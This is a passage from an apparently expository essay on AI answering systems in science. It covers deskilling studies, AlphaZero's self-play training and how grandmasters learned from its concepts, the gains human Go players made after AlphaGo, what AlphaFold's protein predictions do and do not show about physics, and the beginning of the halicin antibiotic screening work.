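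Dennett also proposed licensing and bonding the operators, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators. A bond is money that an operator stands to lose if something goes wrong. To qualify, candidates would have to find the system's weaknesses and gaps in what he calls an inverted Turing test, where the human judge is the one being tested. Examiners must already know the gaps to mark the test, and must update it whenever the developer changes the model. Dennett expected insurers to push developers into looking for flaws, but insurers need records of losses to set a price. They have such records for crane accidents but not for losses caused by believing a false theorem.

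His last proposal is to hold people morally and legally accountable if they encourage more trust in a system than it warrants. This requires a measure of how much trust is warranted, such as an error rate for each kind of use. Such a measure would work well for diagnosis, where later events often show whether an answer was right. All these remedies could help operators learn when to doubt an answer, but an operator with a licence and a long list of the system's known gaps may still have no idea why a correct answer is correct.

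### What happens to people who use the tools

The anthropologist Messeri and the cognitive scientist Crockett (2024) apply a worry like Dennett's to scientists in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They read about 100 papers, manuscripts, conference proceedings and books to find out what scientists hope AI will do for them, according to HealthExec's *3 'illusions,' 3 'visions' that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*. They then used what psychologists know about human reasoning to argue that these hopes make scientists vulnerable to thinking they understand more than they do. They ran no experiment, so the paper gives reasons to expect such illusions but doesn't estimate how common they are.

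Huxley's *AI traps and illusions* lists three illusions. Under the illusion of depth, people mistake a system's knowledge for their own. Under the illusion of breadth, they think they are exploring every possible question when they are exploring only those that AI can help test. For instance, a psychologist who uses a language model in place of human subjects may neglect behaviour the model cannot imitate. Under the illusion of objectivity, people forget that a system reflects the standpoints of those who built it and supplied its data. In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), a Yale news release, Crockett warns that replacing diverse standpoints with AI tools would reverse progress towards including more people's perspectives in science. Messeri and Crockett fear "scientific monocultures", in which a few methods and questions crowd out the rest and science becomes less innovative and more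 prone to error.

Fernandes and colleagues tested something close to the illusion of depth in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026). They had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately, which casts some doubt on Dennett's hope that training will make operators sceptical. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings. But both studies measured how well people thought they had done, and someone can misjudge their score without misjudging how well they understand the problems.

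Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics that scientists collectively studied, and a 22% reduction in their engagement with one another's work. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards areas already rich in data.

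The figures for individual careers probably overstate AI's effect, because ambitious scientists with good funding may be more likely to adopt it. The narrowing is small and is not a direct measure of understanding. It is still relevant to systems that only answer questions, because people choose the questions. If scientists mostly ask what the available tools can answer, the tools' discoveries will come from a shrinking part of science.

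Doctors provide the most direct evidence on lost skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced a system for spotting growths in the bowel, looking only at examinations that doctors carried out without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups or a heavier workload could account for some of the fall. But these were experienced doctors, and a decline within months is faster than Dennett's comparison with map-reading would suggest.

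## AlphaZero and what grandmasters learned from it

The doctors in the Polish study had an AI system available while they worked. Professional Go and chess players study with programs far stronger than they are but have to compete without them, and every move they play is recorded. Their games are therefore a good place to see what people learn from a machine's answers.

### How the programs choose a move

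In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. To handle this many moves, Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which combined two neural networks with a search. The first network learned from 30 million positions in strong players' games to predict where a person would play, according to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*. AlphaGo then played millions of games against itself, and the second network learned from those games to predict the winner from a position. During a game, the first network suggested promising moves, the search explored what might follow, and the second network helped judge the results.

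A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. After three days of training it beat the older version 100–0. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and named the result AlphaZero. It has one network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

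The search then improves on these estimates by simulating many continuations. At each step it favours moves that have a high probability under p, have led to good positions so far, and have been tried few times. The last condition keeps the search from concentrating on one move too early. AlphaZero then chooses a move based on π, the share of simulations that went to each move.

Training begins with a network whose internal numbers, θ, are random. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, and the rules determine the result, z. It then adjusts θ to reduce

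l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the numbers in θ small. Suppose the network values a position at 0.2 and gives one move a probability of 10%, but the search uses 60% of its simulations on that move and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so training raises the value, while the second term pushes the 10% towards 60%. The next search starts from better estimates and produces better training data, so the network improves without anyone supplying examples of good play.

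AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from how it chose which positions to examine.

### Answering a question or playing a game

AlphaZero can be used as a question-answering system that takes a position and returns a move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, note that people have mostly learned from chess engines by asking them about particular positions or moves. Even in AlphaGo's most famous match, a programmer placed its stones at the points shown on a screen. In terms of agency, each system is a model inside a search loop.

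There is also a good case for calling AlphaZero an agent within the game, because it pursues one goal, winning, over a long series of moves that it chooses itself. Schut and colleagues describe its plans as having intermediate goals that nobody asked for, such as capturing a particular piece. But those goals end with the game, and *Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook, points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

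Both descriptions seem right, and which one fits better depends on who makes the next move. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from games in which both sides played as well as it did, so it recommends the best move for a player who can follow it up equally well. Someone who asks for one move and then carries on alone might do better with a simpler move. Drexler's proposal to score advice by what would happen if the client followed it has the same problem when the client can follow only the first step.

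### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and won four of them. On the 37th move of the second game, it left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and put a black stone just beneath a single white one elsewhere. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report saying that the move might have made sense in another situation but was completely unexpected in this one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

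Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. This figure came from the network that had learned to predict human moves, so it estimates how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Google gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won, so people can sometimes find such moves too.

The figure also helps explain how AlphaGo chose the move. The first network rated it as very unlikely, but the search found that it led to positions with a good chance of winning. This explains the program's choice, but a Go player would also want to know what the stone was for. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers, saw after about ten seconds that the stone worked together with the 18 black stones already on the board.

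Someone who had spent months watching AlphaGo play therefore soon understood Move 37. But human players were very unlikely to find it themselves, because they had learned not to consider such moves.

Move 37 was also much harder to verify than Cole's factors. AlphaGo won the game, but the result depended on all of its moves, and Lee might also have lost after a more ordinary 37th move. Nobody can calculate every continuation from that position to the end of the game, so the evidence for the move is the judgement of strong players and programs.

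### Finding concepts that people had not named

Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to people. Its self-play games included all twelve of the most popular human chess openings, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could find many human chess concepts in its network, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for what AlphaZero had learned that people did not know, and first described their method in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

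The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps solve a task and that one player, human or machine, can pass on to another. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The layer the researchers mainly used produces 16,384 of them. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. The direction is a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Researchers have found many concepts of this kind in other networks, but the method will miss any that a network represents in a more complicated way.

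The team started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version had probably learned something there late in training. The search provides the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several worse lines that it rejected. The researchers then looked for the simplest weights that distinguish them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

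Here z⁺ₜ is the activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is those of a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. A working version also needs some margin, because setting every weight to zero would satisfy these conditions. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. The team tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In new cases, the conditions held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts used by Stockfish.

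The researchers tested whether each concept they found was useful for teaching. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept, trained this student on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on the concept's positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

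The researchers then tested for novelty by running 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the main layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games did. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so only about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

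The novelty test is weak evidence that a concept is new to people. The network learned from AlphaZero's games, so its activations might well vary more on positions like those even if nothing in them would surprise a grandmaster. Grandmasters' reactions are better evidence.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The preprint names four participants, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but reports their individual scores anonymously. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and different players got different ones. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

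| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the percentages in both versions fit 7 of 16. Together, the four players went from 25% correct to 46%. Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

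In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained what the advanced pawn changed. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

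Another concept involved gaining space while behind in material. The grandmaster found the right move in one puzzle before being taught the concept, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in another because Black's rook could defend the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook is badly placed there, and White keeps advancing a pawn.

The results are fragile because there were only four people and 52 puzzles in each round. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error seems too low. Scores rose in eight cases, tied in three and fell in two. Because scores change by whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

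The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think top players are less affected by this because they look for such moves anyway. But they also suggest that people and AlphaZero differ partly because people learn principles, such as controlling the centre and protecting the king, that make some good moves look wrong. If so, a few striking examples could lead players to rely less on those principles and score higher on many puzzles without learning any particular concept. The researchers controlled for general improvement in the student networks by training some on random positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have been a similar check.

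The scoring could also have hidden some learning. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. And AlphaZero's move is only the best available guide to the right answer, since nobody has proved it correct.

The players did more than copy, because the final puzzles were new to them. After seeing the analysis, they could also explain individual moves. But the method does not produce a description of the concept. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions, but they warn that these may not capture the full idea and that it may not be clear what the example positions have in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned to use ideas that neither they nor the researchers could fully describe.

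### Human Go after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied a much larger group. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to choose a move in the same position and estimate the player's chance of winning after each choice. Their Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the difference between these two chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

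The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became publicly available. This is the opposite of the loss of skill that Dennett feared, perhaps because players still have to compete without the programs.

Players also began playing new sequences earlier. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not in their records and subtracted its number from 60, so a new sequence at move 10 scores 50. This score jumped after the programs arrived. New moves had been about 0.61 points worse than other moves, but the gap shrank to about 0.09, because new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60.

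Perhaps players had simply memorised what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- Quality rose even between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had left all recorded sequences by move 21.
- Players improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
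- Novelty rose even among new moves that KataGo would not have chosen. It also rose when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the earlier records, so that a copied sequence would no longer count as new.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, though a player could still have copied a program's second choice or a different program's top choice. The tests do not show that players understood why the moves were good, since a player can develop a feel for good positions without being able to explain what makes them good. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

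The blogger TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who trains with AI, thinks the same data show only a minimal effect on human performance (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025). But each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move could add up to around 18 points against an opponent who had not improved, which would be a large advantage in an even game.

A better reason for caution is that the scores come from KataGo. Players had been studying with similar programs, and if those programs and KataGo overrate the same moves, anyone who adopts those moves will score better without playing better. KataGo is so much stronger than any person that shared errors probably account for only a small part of the rise in scores.

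Players' accounts suggest that they copy the programs but also use their own judgement. ZDNet Korea's *AI에게 지고 웃은 이세돌, '먼저 온 미래'를 껴안다* reports that some moves that once looked strange are now standard sequences. At an event for the match's tenth anniversary, the leading professional Shin Jinseo said that everyone now studies Go with AI and that he had tried to make his aggressive style more like the programs'. But he warned players not to give up their own style altogether, according to Asia Today's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간*.

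## AlphaFold: protein structures without a theory of folding

A predicted protein shape is easier to check than a move in Go because a laboratory can measure the actual shape. AlphaFold, from the same company as AlphaGo, answers only the question of what three-dimensional shape a protein takes, given its sequence of amino acids.

A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, and its shape largely determines what it does in a cell. Researchers can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape takes months to years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 unique proteins had a measured structure, while databases held billions of sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

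A person picks the protein, and AlphaFold is a fixed model, the arrangement with the least agency.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2 (2020) starts with a database search for relatives of the protein, mostly from other species. Conventional software lines up their sequences so that corresponding positions share a column. Suppose positions 30 and 85 touch in the folded protein and attract each other because they have opposite charges. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 30 weakens the contact, and a second mutation at position 85 can restore it. Over many generations, the two columns therefore tend to change together. About 98% of pairs of positions that evolve together are close in space, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026).

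The network keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions. A series of 48 blocks updates both tables and passes information between them. Some of the updates work on three positions at a time, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

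The last part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. Because the pieces do not have to stay connected as they move, the network can adjust every part of the protein at once. The result then goes back through the whole network several times for refinement.

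AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted distances around it will match the measured structure. Jumper and colleagues checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains with structures newer than any in the training data. On average, the true accuracy was 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, or about 89 for a chain that scored 90. The correlation was 0.76, so individual chains could be much more or less accurate than their scores.

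The developers first trained AlphaFold on protein structures that laboratories had published by April 2018. They then used the trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the published structures. They built some geometry into the design but few specific rules. For example, AlphaFold predicts structures with correct hydrogen bonds, although nobody gave it a formula for scoring them.

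AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules (ligands). Systems that predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together are called co-folding models. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) explain in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* that AlphaFold 3 relies less on related sequences and produces structures by diffusion, which starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually removes the randomness. ESMFold2, which the Biohub institute in San Francisco released in May 2026, builds on a language model trained on billions of protein sequences. Biohub claims that ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3, according to *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026).

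### The blind test of 2020

Every two years, a contest called CASP tests prediction methods on proteins whose structures laboratories have determined, or will soon determine, but have not yet released. Competing groups receive only the sequences and have three weeks to return predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Nobody can look up the answers, and assessors can score a method without understanding it.

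The main score, GDT_TS, compares the predicted position of one carbon atom in each amino acid with its measured position. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes the score as the average of the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. If the percentages are 75, 90, 97 and 100, the score is 90.5.

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, which is in the range of experimental structures, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the second-best predictions were below 60. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. The assessors knew the group only by a number. One of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either "close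 to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the contest. On 3,144 newer chains with no close match in the training data, Jumper and colleagues found a median error of 1.46 Å. But accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences and for proteins shaped mainly by contact with other proteins.

### Millions of predictions

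By 2024, AlphaFold had predicted structures for almost all of the 200 million known proteins, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024). That October the Academy awarded half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* listed more than 260 million predictions in September 2026. Biohub's atlas, released in May 2026, contains 1.1 billion.

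A laboratory could probably have determined many of these structures, given a year or so for each. But determining all 200 million was not feasible, since that is about 2,000 times the number of unique proteins whose structures experimenters had determined when AlphaFold 2 appeared.

Nobody has measured most of the predicted structures either. Biologists trust them because of AlphaFold's record on other proteins and its confidence scores, but this is a weaker check than multiplying Cole's factors. The least familiar predictions need the most care. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues used AlphaFold to predict how pairs of viral proteins fit together. They sorted the confident predictions into 1,598 types of contact surface, 471 of which had no detectable match among measured structures. Those 471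 may include real discoveries, but there is no similar measured structure to check them against.

A CASP14 target called T1100 shows how a prediction can lead to a confirmed finding. T1100 is a receptor in the membrane of an archaeon, a single-celled organism. Researchers had X-ray data from crystals of the protein but could not work out its structure. Such data record the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase (the position of its peaks), and both are needed to calculate where the atoms are. A good enough model of the protein can supply approximate phases. AlphaFold's model scored about 80, compared with about 55 for the next best, and the researchers used it to solve the structure. Because the X-ray data came from the real protein, they were an independent check on the prediction.

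AlphaFold's confidence scores were meant to tell users which parts of a prediction to trust, but low scores also turned out to be a useful sign of disorder, as Masters and colleagues note. Many proteins contain disordered regions, stretches of the chain that have no fixed shape. A plausible reason for the low scores is that these regions have few stable contacts that can be inferred from related sequences, so the network has little information for placing the amino acids. But a low score can also mean that the database search found too few related sequences. The network returns the same kind of number in both cases, and people had to recognise that some apparent failures were information about the protein.

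### Three questions about folding

Protein folding raises three questions: what shape the chain ends up with, how it gets there, and what physical rules make it take that shape and no other. AlphaFold has largely answered the first for single chains with enough known evolutionary relatives. The Nobel citation, in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), is "for protein structure prediction", which refers to that first question. People often say that AlphaFold solved protein folding, but that phrase covers all three.

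How a protein chain folds matters in medicine because some of the most common diseases of ageing, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, begin when cells fail to ensure that proteins fold correctly. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from AlphaFold for each protein. These structures don't show the physical process of folding, although in sequence they look like a film of it, because they start with every amino acid at the same point, which is physically impossible.

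In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Outeiral, Nissley and Deane tested whether such sequences still contain information about real folding. They used 170 proteins for which there was already experimental data on folding. Ninety fold in a single step, and 80 pass through intermediate shapes. The researchers guessed which kind each protein was from whether the contacts in a program's sequence of structures formed all at once or in stages. AlphaFold 2's sequences gave the right answer about 61% of the time, while a simple rule based only on chain length was right about 66% of the time. The best of the seven other programs did little better than AlphaFold.

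Nobody had trained these programs to predict how proteins fold, so they did not fail at their task. But the result shows that a system can predict a protein's final shape very accurately and reveal almost nothing about how the protein reaches it. Training a network on the folding process would be difficult because there are few experimental structures of the intermediate stages, as *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* points out. AlphaFold's predictions may still help indirectly. *FoldPAthreader* describes a separate program that predicts folding pathways partly by searching AlphaFold's database for distant relatives of a protein.

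Scientists knew long before AlphaFold that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on its sequence and the arrangement of its atoms. This rule is hard to use because nobody has written an energy formula that is both accurate and quick to compute, and even a perfect formula would leave an astronomical number of shapes to search. AlphaFold returns coordinates rather than a formula. Biologists can often see from the coordinates which parts of the protein hold each other in place, but even when the structure is right, they cannot say why the sequence leads to that shape instead of another.

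### Has the network learned physics?

The network might still contain an approximate energy formula, spread across its millions of internal numbers. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) argue that it does in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They suggest that AlphaFold uses related sequences to find roughly the right shape, then refines it with the learned formula. Their "energy" is a score that is best near the true structure and generally gets worse further away, not literal free energy.

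Roney and Ovchinnikov tested whether AlphaFold can recognise a good structure even when it lacks the information to find one. They used 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold each protein's sequence and one decoy at a time, but no related sequences. They then ranked the decoys by AlphaFold's confidence and by how little it changed them. The average rank correlation with the decoys' true quality was 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Rosetta, a program that uses an energy formula designed by people, reached 0.760, and a specialised neural network reached 0.831. Yet without decoys or related sequences, AlphaFold predicted these proteins' structures poorly.

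AlphaFold's training data may have included some of the 133 true structures, which would make good decoys easier to recognise. Roney and Ovchinnikov therefore repeated the test on CASP14 targets, whose structures were not public when AlphaFold was trained, and AlphaFold outperformed every ranking method in the contest. It could not have memorised those structures, although it could have been trained on similar ones.

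Proteins that switch between two different folds are a harder test. A network that had learned the energies should find both folds, because both are stable enough for experimenters to observe. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated more than 280,000 predictions for 92 such proteins with several versions of AlphaFold. They obtained both folds for only 32 proteins, although the training data probably included both folds of most of them. AlphaFold 3 by itself produced both folds for 7. For seven fold-switching proteins outside the training data, about 280,000 more predictions produced one success.

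AlphaFold 2's confidence scores did no better, favouring the lower-energy fold only half the time, as expected by chance. This is evidence that AlphaFold 2 has not learned an energy formula. But a protein's two folds may differ very little in energy, and a rough formula could rank thousands of decoys well and still fail to distinguish the two folds.

Chakravarty and colleagues conclude that some of AlphaFold's successes on fold-switching proteins came from memorizing structures in its training data. Lee and Porter support this with CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers retrained without the alternative shapes. CFold predicted 57% of alternative shapes correctly, mostly those involving small or moderate changes, but it consistently failed on fold-switching proteins. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues disagree, arguing that AlphaFold 2 can infer the second fold from the right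 subset of related sequences. But when Lee and Porter gave CFold the 12 subsets that were supposed to contain this information, none of its 1,200 predictions matched either fold. This seems to be strong evidence that AlphaFold needed to have seen the second fold to predict it, at least for the two proteins involved.

Masters and colleagues tested the models' physical knowledge more directly by altering the place where a ligand binds. One of their examples was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three versions of the enzyme, replacing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which is tiny and removes most of the attraction; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the space; or with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible. They ran AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models on each version and simulated the physics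 separately to see whether ATP should still bind.

| Version of CDK2 | Share of simulated time with ATP bound | What the co-folding models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | All four placed ATP in the site |
| Glycine | 42% | All four kept ATP in the site |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two kept ATP fully in the site; the others moved it but still favoured the site |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP stayed in the site, in several cases overlapping the protein |

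The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulation suggests that ATP would often still bind. The other two results are much stronger evidence, because the models kept ATP where it could not fit. Masters and colleagues then made the same three kinds of change to 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. It kept the ligand in the same position in more than half of the pairs it had predicted correctly before the changes.

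The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers added more and more methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which should stop it from binding to its enzyme, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the binding site. In the simulation, only two methyl groups cut the time it spent bound from 91% to 6%.

Masters and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because a database search still finds the same related proteins and known structures after the changes. Most of the model's input is therefore unchanged and still points to the original site. This explanation also reduces the apparent conflict with Roney and Ovchinnikov, who withheld the related sequences and found that AlphaFold 2 could judge shapes well without them. The co-folding models were given related sequences that were misleading, and their predictions seem to have relied on them. A network could have learned a fair approximation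 to a protein's energy and still give it too little weight when evolutionary evidence points the other way.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found something similar for whole proteins. They altered 200 sequences in ways that should have disrupted folding as much as possible. Even with 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. At 20%, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a trustworthy prediction. Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold relies on memorised structures, but the results were much the same whether or not a protein had a close relative in the training data, and simple memorisation should have produced a difference. The team compared the new predictions only with AlphaFold's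 earlier ones, and nobody made the altered proteins to see how they would fold.

This evidence suggests that AlphaFold has learned a lot about the shapes of natural proteins, and that its predictions often agree with physics because evolution has kept proteins that fold. That agreement becomes unreliable when someone alters a protein in ways that evolution has not tested.

It can also fail on a medically important question. The drug zovegalisib binds to the enzyme PI3Kα in a separate pocket near the well-known ATP site. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* reports that every co-folding model tested predicted the enzyme's overall fold correctly but placed the drug in the ATP site, about 16 Å from its actual position. Masters and colleagues recommend checking such predictions with physical simulations or experiments before relying on them in drug discovery.

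## Halicin: an antibiotic found by a screening model

Researchers can look for new medicines by predicting where a drug binds, or by predicting only whether a molecule has the desired effect. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) took the second approach, using a model to predict which known molecules would stop the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from growing. The model identified, among others, a compound that other researchers were investigating as a diabetes treatment. Stokes and colleagues renamed it halicin and found that it killed several dangerous bacteria, including a strain that resists the antibiotics doctors normally use against it.

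### How the model scores a molecule

The team made its own training data by testing 1,760 samples from a library of approved drugs, plus 800 natural products from plants, animals and microbes. These included 2,335 distinct molecules, 120 of which cut the growth of *E. coli* by at least 80%.

The model is a graph neural network, which treats atoms as points and bonds as the lines between them. Each atom and bond starts with a list of numbers that record basic facts, such as an atom's element and charge or whether a bond is single or double. In each round, every bond updates its list from its neighbours' lists:

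new h_b = f(h_b, Σ h_n)

Here h_b is the list for bond b, Σ h_n is the sum of the lists for the neighbouring bonds, and f is a layer of the trained network. After one round, a bond's list reflects the bonds next to it, and after the five rounds that Stokes and colleagues used, it reflects a much larger piece of the molecule. For example, halicin has a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens) on a five-membered ring, and the lists for the bonds in the nitro group gradually come to reflect the ring too.

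The network then adds up the lists across the molecule. It also attaches 200 standard chemical properties, because five rounds may be too few for information to cross a large molecule. A last layer turns the sum and the properties into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the molecule stops growth. The team averaged the scores of 20 copies of the network, each trained on a different random selection of the data.

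On molecules held back from training, the model had a ROC-AUC of 0.896. This means it gives a randomly chosen active molecule a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one about 90% of the time.

Like AlphaFold, this is a fixed model. People chose the bacterium, the definition of success and the molecules to score.

### From 6,111 candidates to one

The first candidates came from the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 molecules that researchers have investigated for human diseases. Stokes and colleagues later scored two other collections, retraining the model each time on the new laboratory results.

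| Collection | Molecules scored | Molecules tested | Molecules that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Repurposing Hub | 6,111 | 99 with the highest scores | 51 |
| | | 63 with the lowest scores | 2 |
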